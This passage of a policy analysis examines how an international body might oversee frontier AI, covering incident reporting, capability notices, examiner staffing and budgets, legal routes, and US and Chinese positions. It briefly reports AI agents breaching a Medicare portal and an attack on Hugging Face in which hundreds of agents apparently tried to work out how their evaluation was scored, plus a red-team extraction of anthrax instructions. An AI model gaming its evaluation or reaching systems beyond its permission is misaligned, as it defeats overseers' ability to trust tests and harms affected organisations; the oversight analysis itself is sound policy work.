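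In an open letter of 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says the scientists wanted developers to initially disconnect frontier models from external networks and submit to independent oversight. They said voluntary commitments were not enough, and urged organisations working with cyber-capable models to adopt strict containment immediately rather than wait for governments.

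The two halves of the proposal would work better together. With an agreed containment standard, a breach of containment could trigger a report, so a company would not have to decide whether the harm was serious. Keeping models off external networks would also prevent incidents like the one at the Medicare portal. But some agents have to learn to use the internet, so the standard would have to specify which tests must come before a developer connects them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters four days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. That may be true of developers' duties inside Europe, but the Act cannot require the US government to warn the Australian government.

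### Should countries report capabilities before anything goes wrong?

Federico Fusco, of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, argued in a paper of 16 November that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before any incident happens. If a new model can find security flaws that earlier ones missed, a hospital becomes easier to attack on the day criminals get access to the model, but an incident report is made only after someone has been harmed.

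According to Biometric Update, Fusco would require a confidential notification to a regulator, followed by a risk assessment, precautions and different levels of access for different users. To spare small developers and legitimate security researchers, these duties are meant to apply only where a model has serious cyber capability and the people or systems it might harm are foreseeably exposed. Fusco also wants the assessment to cover the model's safeguards and tools as well as the model itself, and wants regulators to revisit the assessment after updates.

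AISI's early test of GPT-6.2 Astra let the British government warn organisations in Britain. A country without a testing institute, or without an invitation from OpenAI, had to rely on what Britain and the company chose to publish.

Capability notices would be harder to enforce than incident reports. An agent's entry into the Medicare portal is a definite event, but whether a model has "serious" cyber capability depends on the test, the harness and the scoring rule. A developer could also delay the notice by delaying the test. If every government received the notice, spies would learn which model was worth stealing.

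A short notice could avoid part of that risk. It might give the kind of capability, the expected release date and the kinds of systems at risk, without explaining how the model does it. The host state could have a fixed period to repair its own systems before sending the notice. Fusco proposes notifying a regulator, so governments would still have to agree to pass the warnings on to one another. It makes sense for them to start by reporting incidents, which they would argue about less, and add capabilities once their institutes get comparable results.

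### Who reports to whom?

If companies reported only to their own government, that government could withhold the warning from other countries to protect a national champion, avoid embarrassment or keep a security flaw secret. Reporting directly to an international body would be quicker, but the body would have no power over a company that stayed silent, and the company's government might forbid the company to report.

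A developer could instead warn its government and the owner of the affected system at the same time. Its government would then have 24 hours to pass the warning to the other country's national contact point and to the international body. The body would need the warning even if the developer could not yet say which countries were affected. Hugging Face, for example, is based in the United States but has an office in Paris and users almost everywhere.

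Victims should be able to report as well. A forthcoming US rule will give companies in critical sectors 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). If the body received such reports from several countries, it could ask a developer's government whether the same agent was responsible. The government would have to answer within a day, as countries must when WHO asks about an outbreak.

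Investigators would also need evidence from both sides of the border. The laboratory has records of what its agent did and why, while the victim has logs of what the agent reached. METR published its outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation was scored. But OpenAI commissioned the inquiry, and Hugging Face's government had no guaranteed role in it.

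A treaty could let the affected country send an expert to the host state's investigation, as in aviation. The investigation's sole purpose would be to prevent a repeat, and the developer would have to keep the evidence intact in the meantime. The American practices already ask developers to preserve model weights and test environments as far as an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Laboratories may object to showing foreign experts their logs, so the experts might have to read them in a secure room.

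### Secrecy and liability

A report can help an attacker if it explains a flaw that nobody has fixed. Hundreds of organisations may use the same software as the first victim, and a central registry of unpatched flaws would be an obvious target for spies. These risks justify restricting technical details, but not withholding the warning. A warning to the Australian government that an agent had opened its files would not have needed to include instructions for doing the same to another portal. Only the system's owner, the software's maker and the officials helping them need the details straight away.

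Reports can be published later. The scientists wanted the registry to become public eventually, and the American practices ask developers to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Without a deadline, publication might never happen. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A registry could use the same period and let a government ask for more time if it gave reasons. Secrecy is also a problem in domestic policy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration's framework for frontier models had no process for companies to report pre-release incidents publicly.

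Fear of liability may be harder to overcome. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want exactly this information. The fall in Danish pilots' reports after disclosure became compulsory suggests that companies would report less, or write their reports with their lawyers. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for that category, even the maximum fine is only 0.2 per cent of revenue and could easily be less than the cost of the lawsuit that an honest report would invite.

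American officials are unlikely to offer immunity. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said of AI products that hack into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also rejected relieving laboratories of liability, according to Hindustan Times. A treaty could leave that liability in place but bar courts and regulators from using a company's incident report as evidence against it. Victims could still sue using their own logs and other records. A company that hid an incident would lose the protection and face a penalty large enough that hiding the incident would cost more than reporting it.

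## Who would staff such a body, on whose machines, and at what cost?

A 100-person unit that evaluated ten frontier models a year might cost about $59 million annually, less than governments now pay for the OPCW. That estimate depends heavily on how much computing each evaluation needs. Recruitment may be harder than funding, because the engineers who know how to test these models can earn many times a UN salary at the companies they would examine.

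The IAEA plans to spend €171.4 million on nuclear verification in 2026, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). It has about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, which works out to about 40 days each.

OPCW (2024) lists the posts planned for 2025 at the chemical inspectorate, and OPCW (2025) sets its budget for 2026. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers the organisation that monitors the world for nuclear tests. The organisation has never carried out a real on-site inspection, because the treaty banning tests is not yet in force. The figures for Britain's AISI come from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

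| Body | Staff | Inspectors or examiners | Budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | About 2,500 in the whole agency (undated) | About 350 (undated) | €171.4m for nuclear verification (2026) | IAEA, heise online |
| OPCW | 471 posts (2025) | 103 (2025) | €82.9m, including €33.2m for verification (2026) | OPCW, OPCW |
| CTBTO | 325 (end of 2025) | 33 preparing for inspections | $80.6m plus €58.7m (2026) | CTBTO |
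| UK AISI | About 100 (May 2026) | Most of the staff | £360m in all, over an unstated period | The Star |

AISI itself reports a higher figure of more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Its American counterpart, CAISI, will receive only about $10 million this year.

### The skills a unit of 100 would need

Fewer than a quarter of the OPCW's posts are on inspection teams. Another 44 are in its confidentiality and security office, and many of the rest are in administration, translation and support for meetings. At the CTBTO, about two-thirds of the staff work on verification. A new unit of 100 people would therefore have far fewer than 100 examiners. One plausible division is:

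- 30 evaluation engineers, to build and run the tests and work out whether a poor score reflects the model or the test;
- 15 training and hardware specialists, to read compute logs, repeat parts of a run and look for tampering;
- 12 cyber experts, to design simulated networks and judge how serious an attack is;
- six biological and chemical experts;
- 10 investigators, to interview employees and compare their accounts with the records;
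- 10 security staff, to protect weights, test questions and the unit's own computers;
- five lawyers, to negotiate access and handle disputes over confidentiality;
- 12 managers and administrators.

The biologists and chemists are few but hard to replace. AISI's testers recently sent a chatbot thousands of automated questions and got it to give instructions for making anthrax. Engineers can extract such instructions, but someone with laboratory experience has to judge whether they would work.

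Ordinary recruitment rules could exclude some of the best candidates. An early 2026 OPCW vacancy notice, *Inspector (P-3)*, generally requires an advanced degree and five years' relevant experience, or a first degree and seven years. The leader of AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, is 25. A new body would do better to select engineers by giving them a practical test.

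### How far UN pay falls short

The OPCW inspector's post, at P-3, a middle grade on the UN scale, pays about $8,727 a month, or $105,000 a year. A more junior P-2 post there pays about $83,000 a year, while the head of the verification division earns about $191,000, according to OPCW's *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, or about $195,000.

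Most of the pay gap with AISI disappears after tax. Salaries on the UN scale are normally free of national income tax, whereas a £145,000 salary in Britain leaves about £89,000 after income tax and national insurance. That is about $119,000, only 14 per cent more than the OPCW inspector's pay.

The pay gap with the laboratories is much larger. The Star reported that many AISI employees had given up multimillion-dollar packages, and a package of $2 million would pay a P-3 inspector for 19 years. AISI persuades people to accept the loss for a few years as a "tour of duty", and its early access to models and direct contact with the prime minister's office help it do so. An international body could also offer interesting work, but only if it had models to test. If it hired engineers before securing that access, the best of them would probably leave.

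### Ways round the pay gap

Governments or companies could lend staff and keep paying them, as CTBTO members already do with "cost-free experts". But people on loan may feel loyal to whoever pays them. Even the suspicion of this can do serious damage, as it did to UNSCOM, which relied on borrowed staff and was accused of spying.

Staff on loan from an AI company might also own its shares. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and in May 2026 looked likely to reach $900 billion. A holding worth $10,000 at the lower valuation could be worth over $2 million at the higher one, before dilution by new shares. Few engineers would give that up for a two-year secondment. Those who kept their shares could not credibly examine their employer or its rivals, but could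 still help build tests.

A low salary is easier to accept for a fixed term. The OPCW gives inspectors two-year contracts and lets professional staff serve for no more than seven years. With 103 people on its inspection teams, it has to replace about 15 a year even if everyone stays for the full seven. In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the director-general reported that the limit made it difficult to keep the right mix of specialists. In November 2024, member states let him rehire former inspectors, which he said had noticeably improved the organisation's work. Four months later, they let him do the same for other time-limited posts in exceptional cases.

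Losing experienced staff might matter less in AI, where technical skills go out of date quickly. It would still hurt investigations, since a new examiner would not know how a particular laboratory keeps its records or what it said last time. Fixed terms also give examiners a reason to go easy on laboratories they hope to work for next, so the body might have to impose a waiting period and pay people during it.

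More than 20 IAEA members provide equipment, training and experts for safeguards through national support programmes, the first of which the United States started in 1977. These programmes give inspectors technology that the agency could not develop alone, but each donor decides what to offer and can stop giving. The agency as a whole also depends heavily on donations. Its regular budget does not cover €159.4 million of the operational work planned for 2026, more than a quarter of the total. An AI body with a similar arrangement would rely on the few countries with strong AI institutes, mainly the United States and Britain, and other members might doubt its independence.

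Contractors are the quickest option. Firms and non-profits such as Irregular and METR already have the skills and can pay more than the UN. Their dependence on developers would matter less if the international body chose and paid them itself and gave each model to two of them, much as the OPCW does with samples and designated laboratories. The body would still need enough expert staff of its own to notice a poor evaluation. The safest division seems to be for contractors and seconded engineers to build tools, while permanent staff choose the tests and sign the findings.

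### Whose computers?

Examiners who test a model through the developer's interface need few computers of their own, because the model runs on the developer's machines. They would mainly have to provide the simulated networks and tools that an agent uses. This arrangement suits a new body, and examiners can test the model with its safeguards off if the developer agrees. But the developer can see the questions unless it uses something like the secure enclaves in the Gemini trial. It can also limit the computing available for the tests, which can make its model look safer than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported AISI's warning in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

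Working at the developer's site allows deeper tests, including study of the model's internal activity, without the weights leaving the building. But examiners have to be able to get there, and one who waited two weeks for a visa could miss an entire ten-day training run. Members of the chemical weapons treaty are supposed to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. The OPCW reported that, by May 2025, 75 per cent of members had issued or promised such visas or did not require any. Another 15 per cent gave shorter visas, and the rest had not replied or had sent incomplete information.

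Rented machines are the obvious choice for models with public weights, such as Kimi K3. For a closed model, the developer would have to send its weights to a data centre it might not control. The largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, either build frontier models or have large stakes in companies that do, so renting from one of them could mean handing a developer's weights to a competitor.

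A shared facility would avoid that by giving the examiners their own machines, ideally a cluster that both they and the AI laboratory trust. People usually cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as the precedent. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and its members pay according to their national income. Together they built accelerators that most of them could not have afforded alone. CERN's founding convention bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

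CERN shows that governments can jointly own expensive equipment and run it for 70 years. It is of little use as a precedent for inspection, because it does not enter its members' own laboratories or check their declarations, and its experiments do not expose members' commercial secrets. Physicists want to bring their experiments to CERN, while a company might fight to keep its model weights away from an international body. Politics also affects CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 over the war in Ukraine.

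AI chips may also need replacing after four or five years, whereas CERN's largest accelerator runs in a tunnel that workers finished digging in 1988. Governments that funded an AI facility would therefore soon have to agree to pay again.

### A budget for ten models a year

The largest uncertainty is computing, so it is worth calculating from the beginning. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example fills about 400 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold one copy and leave some room for the model's work. Suppose that examiners make 1,000 long attempts with each model, that each attempt occupies one server, and that it lasts 42.6 hours, the median for Astra in one of AISI's tests. Then:

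1,000 attempts × 42.6 hours × 8 chips = 340,800 chip-hours

Fine-tuning, repeated experiments and the study of internal activity might double that to 681,600 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, testing each model would cost about $2 million. A server can handle several attempts at once, which would lower the cost, but many frontier models may be larger than this one, which would raise it.

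All the figures in the budget are assumptions:

| Line | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' salaries | 63 engineers and scientists at $300,000, including benefits | $18.9m |
| Other salaries | 37 people at $180,000, including benefits | $6.7m |
| Computing | Ten models at about $2.04m each | $20.4m |
| Security | Vetting, secure rooms, isolated computers and practice attacks | $6.0m |
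| Travel | 240 two-week trips at $8,000 | $1.9m |
| Offices and administration | $50,000 per person | $5.0m |
| Total | | $58.9m |

The assumed cost of $180,000 for each ordinary staff member is reasonable, since the OPCW's inspections programme costs about €157,000 per post, including travel and equipment. The $300,000 for each specialist would allow a salary of about $200,000 plus benefits, which is more than the OPCW pays its head of verification. Governments would have to approve an exception to UN grades. The travel budget would cover about 46 days of travel for each of the 63 specialists and 10 investigators, slightly more than IAEA inspectors spend in the field.

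Changing one assumption at a time has very different effects:

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Developers provide the computing free | $38m |
| Everyone costs $180,000 | $51m |
| Travel costs double | $61m |
| Security costs double | $65m |
| Specialists cost $2m each, as at a laboratory | $166m |
| Each model needs ten times as much computing | $243m |

Computing affects the total cost most, and a tenfold increase is plausible. If a model never attacks a forbidden target in 1,000 attempts, examiners can be 95 per cent confident only that its attack rate is below about three in 1,000. Lowering that limit to three in 10,000 would take 10,000 attempts. Free computing from developers would save a third of the budget, but it would also let developers decide how thorough the tests are.

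Buying chips might be cheaper than renting. The baseline needs 6.8 million chip-hours a year, enough to keep almost 780 chips running constantly. If 1,000 chips cost $40 million, including their servers and building, and last four years, owning them would cost about $11 million a year with electricity, compared with $20.4 million in rent. The saving would shrink if the chips stood idle between launches or the body had to hire more people to maintain them.

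### Finding the money while the UN is cutting

The UN is poorly placed to fund the unit's $59 million a year at the moment. Its regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion and largely follows a proposal to cut funding by 15 per cent and staffing by almost 19 per cent, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves $3.45 Billion UN Regular Budget For 2026* (2025). The unit would take up 1.7 per cent of that budget and need 100 new posts while the UN is abolishing 2,900. IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reported that members owed the UN $1.586 billion by December 2025, almost 27 times the unit's annual cost.

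Setting up a separate organisation would not remove the problem. IAEA members refused even an increase to match inflation, which cut €51 million from the draft budget for 2026 and 2027. Yet Defense News reported in 2024 that the nuclear material under the agency's safeguards had grown by 25 per cent in a decade. The CTBTO's budget is frozen too. Members also pay late. In the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, the EU complained that €124.2 million of the IAEA's contributions for 2025 were still outstanding, nearly a third of the total. A similar shortfall would leave the AI unit about $18 million short, equal to most of its computing budget.

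Developers could pay instead. The baseline comes to $5.9 million for each model, about 8 per cent of the $75 million it would cost to rent 100,000 chips at the same price for the 250-hour training run in the earlier example. A fee of that size would be noticeable but affordable. The chemical weapons treaty provides a small precedent, because states reimburse the OPCW for checking the destruction of their own weapons. If companies paid the examiners directly, however, they could threaten to pay late. Host governments could instead collect the fee before training began and pass it on whatever the examiners found.

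## What legal form could it take?

Treaties bind states, but the laboratories are companies. If the United States ratified a treaty that provided for international examiners, OpenAI could probably still keep them out until Congress passed a law requiring it to admit them. A company could also agree by contract to admit examiners, without any treaty. An international body therefore needs a law in the host state, the company's agreement or, ideally, both.

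Chemical inspections show how much international inspectors' access depends on the host state's law. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass a law applying it to companies, and inspectors did not visit American industrial sites until 2000. The law also weakened the treaty's requirements by making the government get a warrant if a company refuses entry and by letting the president block an inspection that might threaten national security. A president with the same power over AI examinations could block the examination of almost any frontier model.

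A contract is quicker to arrange and can give examiners more access than a legislature would, such as access to a model with its safeguards off. But contracts expire, companies can usually cancel them, and a court is more likely to award money for a breach than to order a laboratory to give examiners access. A contract also doesn't protect a company that disobeys its own government.

Public promises may be legally enforceable to some extent. Companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 promised to hire external auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke such a promise. The commission could perhaps do the same for a promise to admit international examiners, but it would have little reason to act if the White House had asked the company to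 break that promise.

| Route | Time needed | Access to laboratories | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty agency | Several years, including negotiation | A right of entry, once the host state has joined and changed its law | Formal withdrawal by a host state |
| UN unit | One to two years | Whatever companies and host states allow | A vote, a budget cut or a company's refusal |
| Small group of states | Months for an informal agreement, years for a treaty | Laboratories in member countries, and products sold there | Withdrawal by an important member |
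| Audits of national regulators | Several years | None directly, because national examiners do the work | Large markets ignoring the results |

### A treaty agency

The IAEA's Statute opened for signature on 26 October 1956 and entered into force nine months later, on 29 July 1957. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which had been negotiated for more than a decade, took four years and three months to go from signature to entry into force, from January 1993 to April 1997. In November 2026 Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even the IAEA's Statute would have missed that deadline, because diplomats worked on it for almost three years before it opened for signature.

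The IAEA started quickly partly because its Statute let states join without opening their whole nuclear industries to inspectors. The requirement to do so came with the NPT, which entered into force in 1970, and the agency published its model inspection agreement two years later.

Governments could set up an AI agency first and negotiate its access to laboratories later. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the NPT left the details of inspections to agreements between each state and the IAEA, and suggests that an AI treaty could also leave out many numerical thresholds. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a general treaty that governments would adopt swiftly, with protocols on the most urgent issues. With either approach, governments might sign the general treaty but never agree on access.

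One AI treaty already exists. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in September 2024 and needs only five ratifications to enter into force, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Its signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that it adds no duties specific to general-purpose models. States apply its principles through their own laws, and the convention provides no examiners.

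The number of ratifications a treaty requires, and from which states, can determine whether it ever works. If an AI treaty required both the United States and China to ratify it, either could block it by not ratifying. Without that requirement, the treaty might take effect before either joined, leaving the agency with hardly any frontier laboratories to examine. The IAEA's Statute required ratification by some major powers but not all. It needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from a list of five nuclear and industrial powers, so no single power could block it.

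### Working without the treaty

The treaty banning nuclear tests has a much stricter rule for entry into force, requiring ratification by 44 named states. It opened for signature in September 1996, but the United States and China signed and never ratified it, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

The CTBTO operates anyway, through a preparatory commission that the signatory states set up in November 1996, with its own staff and budget, to get the monitoring system ready. Thirty years later, it is still officially a preparatory commission. Most of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are operating. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and atmosphere, and radioactive material in the air. Analysts in Vienna process the data and share the results with member states. The network detected all six nuclear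 tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

Until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect, no member can demand an on-site inspection. If the CTBTO's stations record a suspicious tremor but detect no radioactive gas, it cannot send a team to find out whether the tremor was a small nuclear test. The CTBTO also relies on governments to host stations and pay contributions even though the treaty is not yet in force.

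Governments that signed an AI treaty could create a similar commission immediately. It could train examiners, test models with public weights and receive incident reports while parliaments debated ratification. To enter a laboratory, it would need separate permission from the company and the host state. This would limit it more than it limits the CTBTO, because seismic instruments in other countries can detect an underground explosion but not a training run.

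### A unit inside the UN

The General Assembly can create a new body by vote, without a treaty that parliaments must ratify. Member states promised the Scientific Panel in September 2024 and established it 11 months later. Its members' terms began on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara. Desmarais (2026) reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that the appointments went ahead despite strong opposition from the United States.

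The same vote could not have forced an American laboratory to admit inspectors, because General Assembly resolutions generally do not bind states except on the UN's internal affairs. The Security Council can impose binding inspections, as it did on Iraq, but the United States and China can each veto them.

Accascina proposes an evaluation unit whose access to laboratories would be voluntary. He would create it through UN80, Guterres's programme for reorganising the UN and cutting its costs, and argues that this would not require a new agency at first.

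The International Computing Centre, which provides computing services to UN agencies, could supply offices, contracts and secure computers, but the unit would still have to recruit people who can evaluate frontier models. UN status would help the unit keep secrets. Under a 1946 convention, the UN's archives are inviolable, so a competitor could not use a court order to get a laboratory's files. The UN is also immune from lawsuits, so a laboratory would want an arbitration clause in its contract in case the unit leaked its information.

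Accascina thinks laboratories would cooperate because UN testing would reassure customers and governments outside the United States and Britain, and might spare the laboratories a separate deal with every country. That is plausible for a company selling to governments that distrust American testing. The White House accord may also allow UN testing. According to the Cato Institute, companies can choose their own auditor and no government has to license it, so a company could in principle appoint the UN unit.

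He also compares today's rivalry between the United States and China with the one between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1953, four years before the IAEA opened. But the nuclear powers had a common interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that powerful states' interests in regulating AI diverge more, and that some might use monitoring to learn about their rivals' best companies.

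### A smaller group that others can join

A group of willing governments could start without the rest of the UN. Trager and colleagues suggest that this may be necessary for an early agreement, and that the prospect of being left out could encourage other countries to negotiate. The 22 leaders who signed the joint call in September 2026 are an obvious starting point. One of the call's organisers, Finland's president Alexander Stubb, prefers a body like the IAEA inside the UN but wants to keep other options open, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

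These governments could pool their experts under an informal agreement within months. Getting access to laboratories would be harder. The United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), so most frontier laboratories would be outside the group's territory. Members could keep a model off their markets until their examiners had tested it, but they would have to act together, because a company might simply stay out of one small market. Even then, they could only block sales and could not insist on seeing a training run.

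The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, shows how a small group can expand. The G7 founded it in 1989 with 16 members. More than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards, most of them through regional partner bodies. The FATF had an advantage that the 22 governments lack, because its members included the world's main financial centres from the start and other countries needed access to their banks.

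Governments may end up using several routes at once. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) predicted overlapping institutions instead of a single agency. By October 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) described three efforts under way: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's universal process. An informal coalition could develop testing methods that a treaty agency later adopted, but laboratories might also have to answer the same questions for several bodies.

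### Auditing the regulators

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, checks whether governments can supervise their airlines and airports, and leaves them to inspect the aircraft. Its members agreed to these safety audits in 1997 (Donoghue, 2010, *A New Approach*). From 2005 to 2010, ICAO carried out about 40 audits a year and required every member to host at least one. This fixed cycle was costly and gave every country the same attention, and ICAO then replaced it with continuous monitoring.

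Auditors ask standard questions about eight parts of a country's system, including its aviation law, its inspectors' qualifications and how it deals with safety problems. The law must give national inspectors access to aircraft, facilities, staff and records. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* for 2022 to 2024 gives countries an average score of 68.67 per cent. Of the eight areas scored, the weakest was resolving safety problems, at 57.14 per cent, followed by surveillance of the industry and the qualifications of technical staff, both at about 63 per cent. Countries were better at passing aviation laws than at finding and fixing problems, and an auditor of AI regulators should expect the same. ICAO postponed ten of its visits and reviews over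 the three years at governments' request.

It is hard to tell how much the audits improve safety. ICAO reported an average of 66.30 per cent for 185 countries by 2018, but the later figure covers a different group of audits, so the difference doesn't show progress. Trager and colleagues describe a clearer success in Kyrgyzstan, where experts from several countries helped the government resolve a significant safety concern after an audit in 2016. Much of the pressure to improve comes from other governments. The US aviation regulator does its own assessments of countries against ICAO's standards and can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country fails.

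The FATF puts more public pressure on governments. Teams that include experts from other countries assess whether a government has adopted 40 recommendations and whether its system achieves 11 practical results, such as confiscating criminals' money. A country with serious weaknesses can go on the "grey list" while it carries out an agreed plan to correct them. Countries with the worst weaknesses go on the "black list", and the FATF asks its members to tell their banks to take extra care in dealings with these countries, or to impose stronger restrictions.

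Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the FATF's grey list reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Pakistan, listed in 2018, passed a series of new laws and completed two action plans before the FATF removed it in 2022. This is good evidence that governments change their laws to get off the list, but much weaker evidence that money laundering falls, because criminals hide their transactions and a government can pass a law without enforcing it well.

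Trager and colleagues would apply the same approach to AI through an International AI Organization. It would certify that a country had suitable rules and could enforce them. As an example, they suggest that countries license three things:

- the development and release of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold;
- companies that train models above a certain amount of computing;
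- data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

Countries in the scheme would refuse imports of products that used AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell chips to that country. They might also have to write these restrictions into law to get their own certificates. Punishment would then be automatic unless a government made a political effort to prevent it, whereas under most treaties governments have to make that effort to punish anyone. The organisation could inspect companies directly if their country asked it to, which would help countries without their own experts.

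The proposal would not require a treaty, since governments could adopt the restrictions in their own trade laws. It would also keep foreign examiners out of the leading laboratories, which should make it easier for the United States and China to accept. But other countries would have to trust American examiners to report honestly on American companies. An auditor could check the examiners' powers, training and records, and perhaps watch them work, but would struggle to notice if they had missed a dangerous model.

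Trager and colleagues support the trade penalties by citing a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But governments may attach such penalties mainly to aims they already take seriously, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

The United States might fail an AI audit modelled on ICAO's, which would check whether a country's law gives national examiners access. In August 2026, De Mooy wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the federal process for reviewing models before release had no published criteria and no legal basis beyond government pressure on the companies. If the United States were denied a certificate, other countries would have to refuse American models that many of their businesses use. The FATF and ICAO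 get much of their influence from countries' need for American banks and airports, but an AI certifier would have to use trade penalties against the United States. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic penalties could collapse if even a few large markets left the scheme.

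## Would the United States, China and the laboratories accept it?

As of early December 2026, the United States and China both seem willing to warn each other about AI incidents and to compare some testing methods. Neither has offered to let an international examiner into a laboratory, and the US government rejects global oversight of AI outright. Several leading companies want more international cooperation than Washington does, but they can hardly admit foreign examiners if their own government objects.

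### What supporters and opponents said in September

The governments most in favour set out their position on 21 September in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with compulsory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
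- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make trusted evaluation available in every region.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The signatories ask states only to "explore" an institution, and they do not say how much access is enough. They also ask for testing before release, so a body that did only what they describe could miss an accident during a training run.

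The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. None came from the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan or South Korea. The list remained open to other leaders.

Two days later, France chaired what the Center on International Cooperation described as the Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI fell within the Council's responsibilities because it made dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" and said no Council member could contain them alone, Arab News reported.

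Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most specific requests. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that he wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that governments accountable to the public should help shape them.

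The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders.

The United States disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, urged governments to build their own expertise and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices. He warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

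Washington's view of international bodies had barely changed in a year. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. But Washington's view of talks with China had changed a good deal.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

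The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in California. A large American delegation travelled to Switzerland the next year to continue them. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so, the two sides agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

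The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in spring 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). At the Washington summit later that week, the two governments announced an incident channel and a regular AI dialogue.

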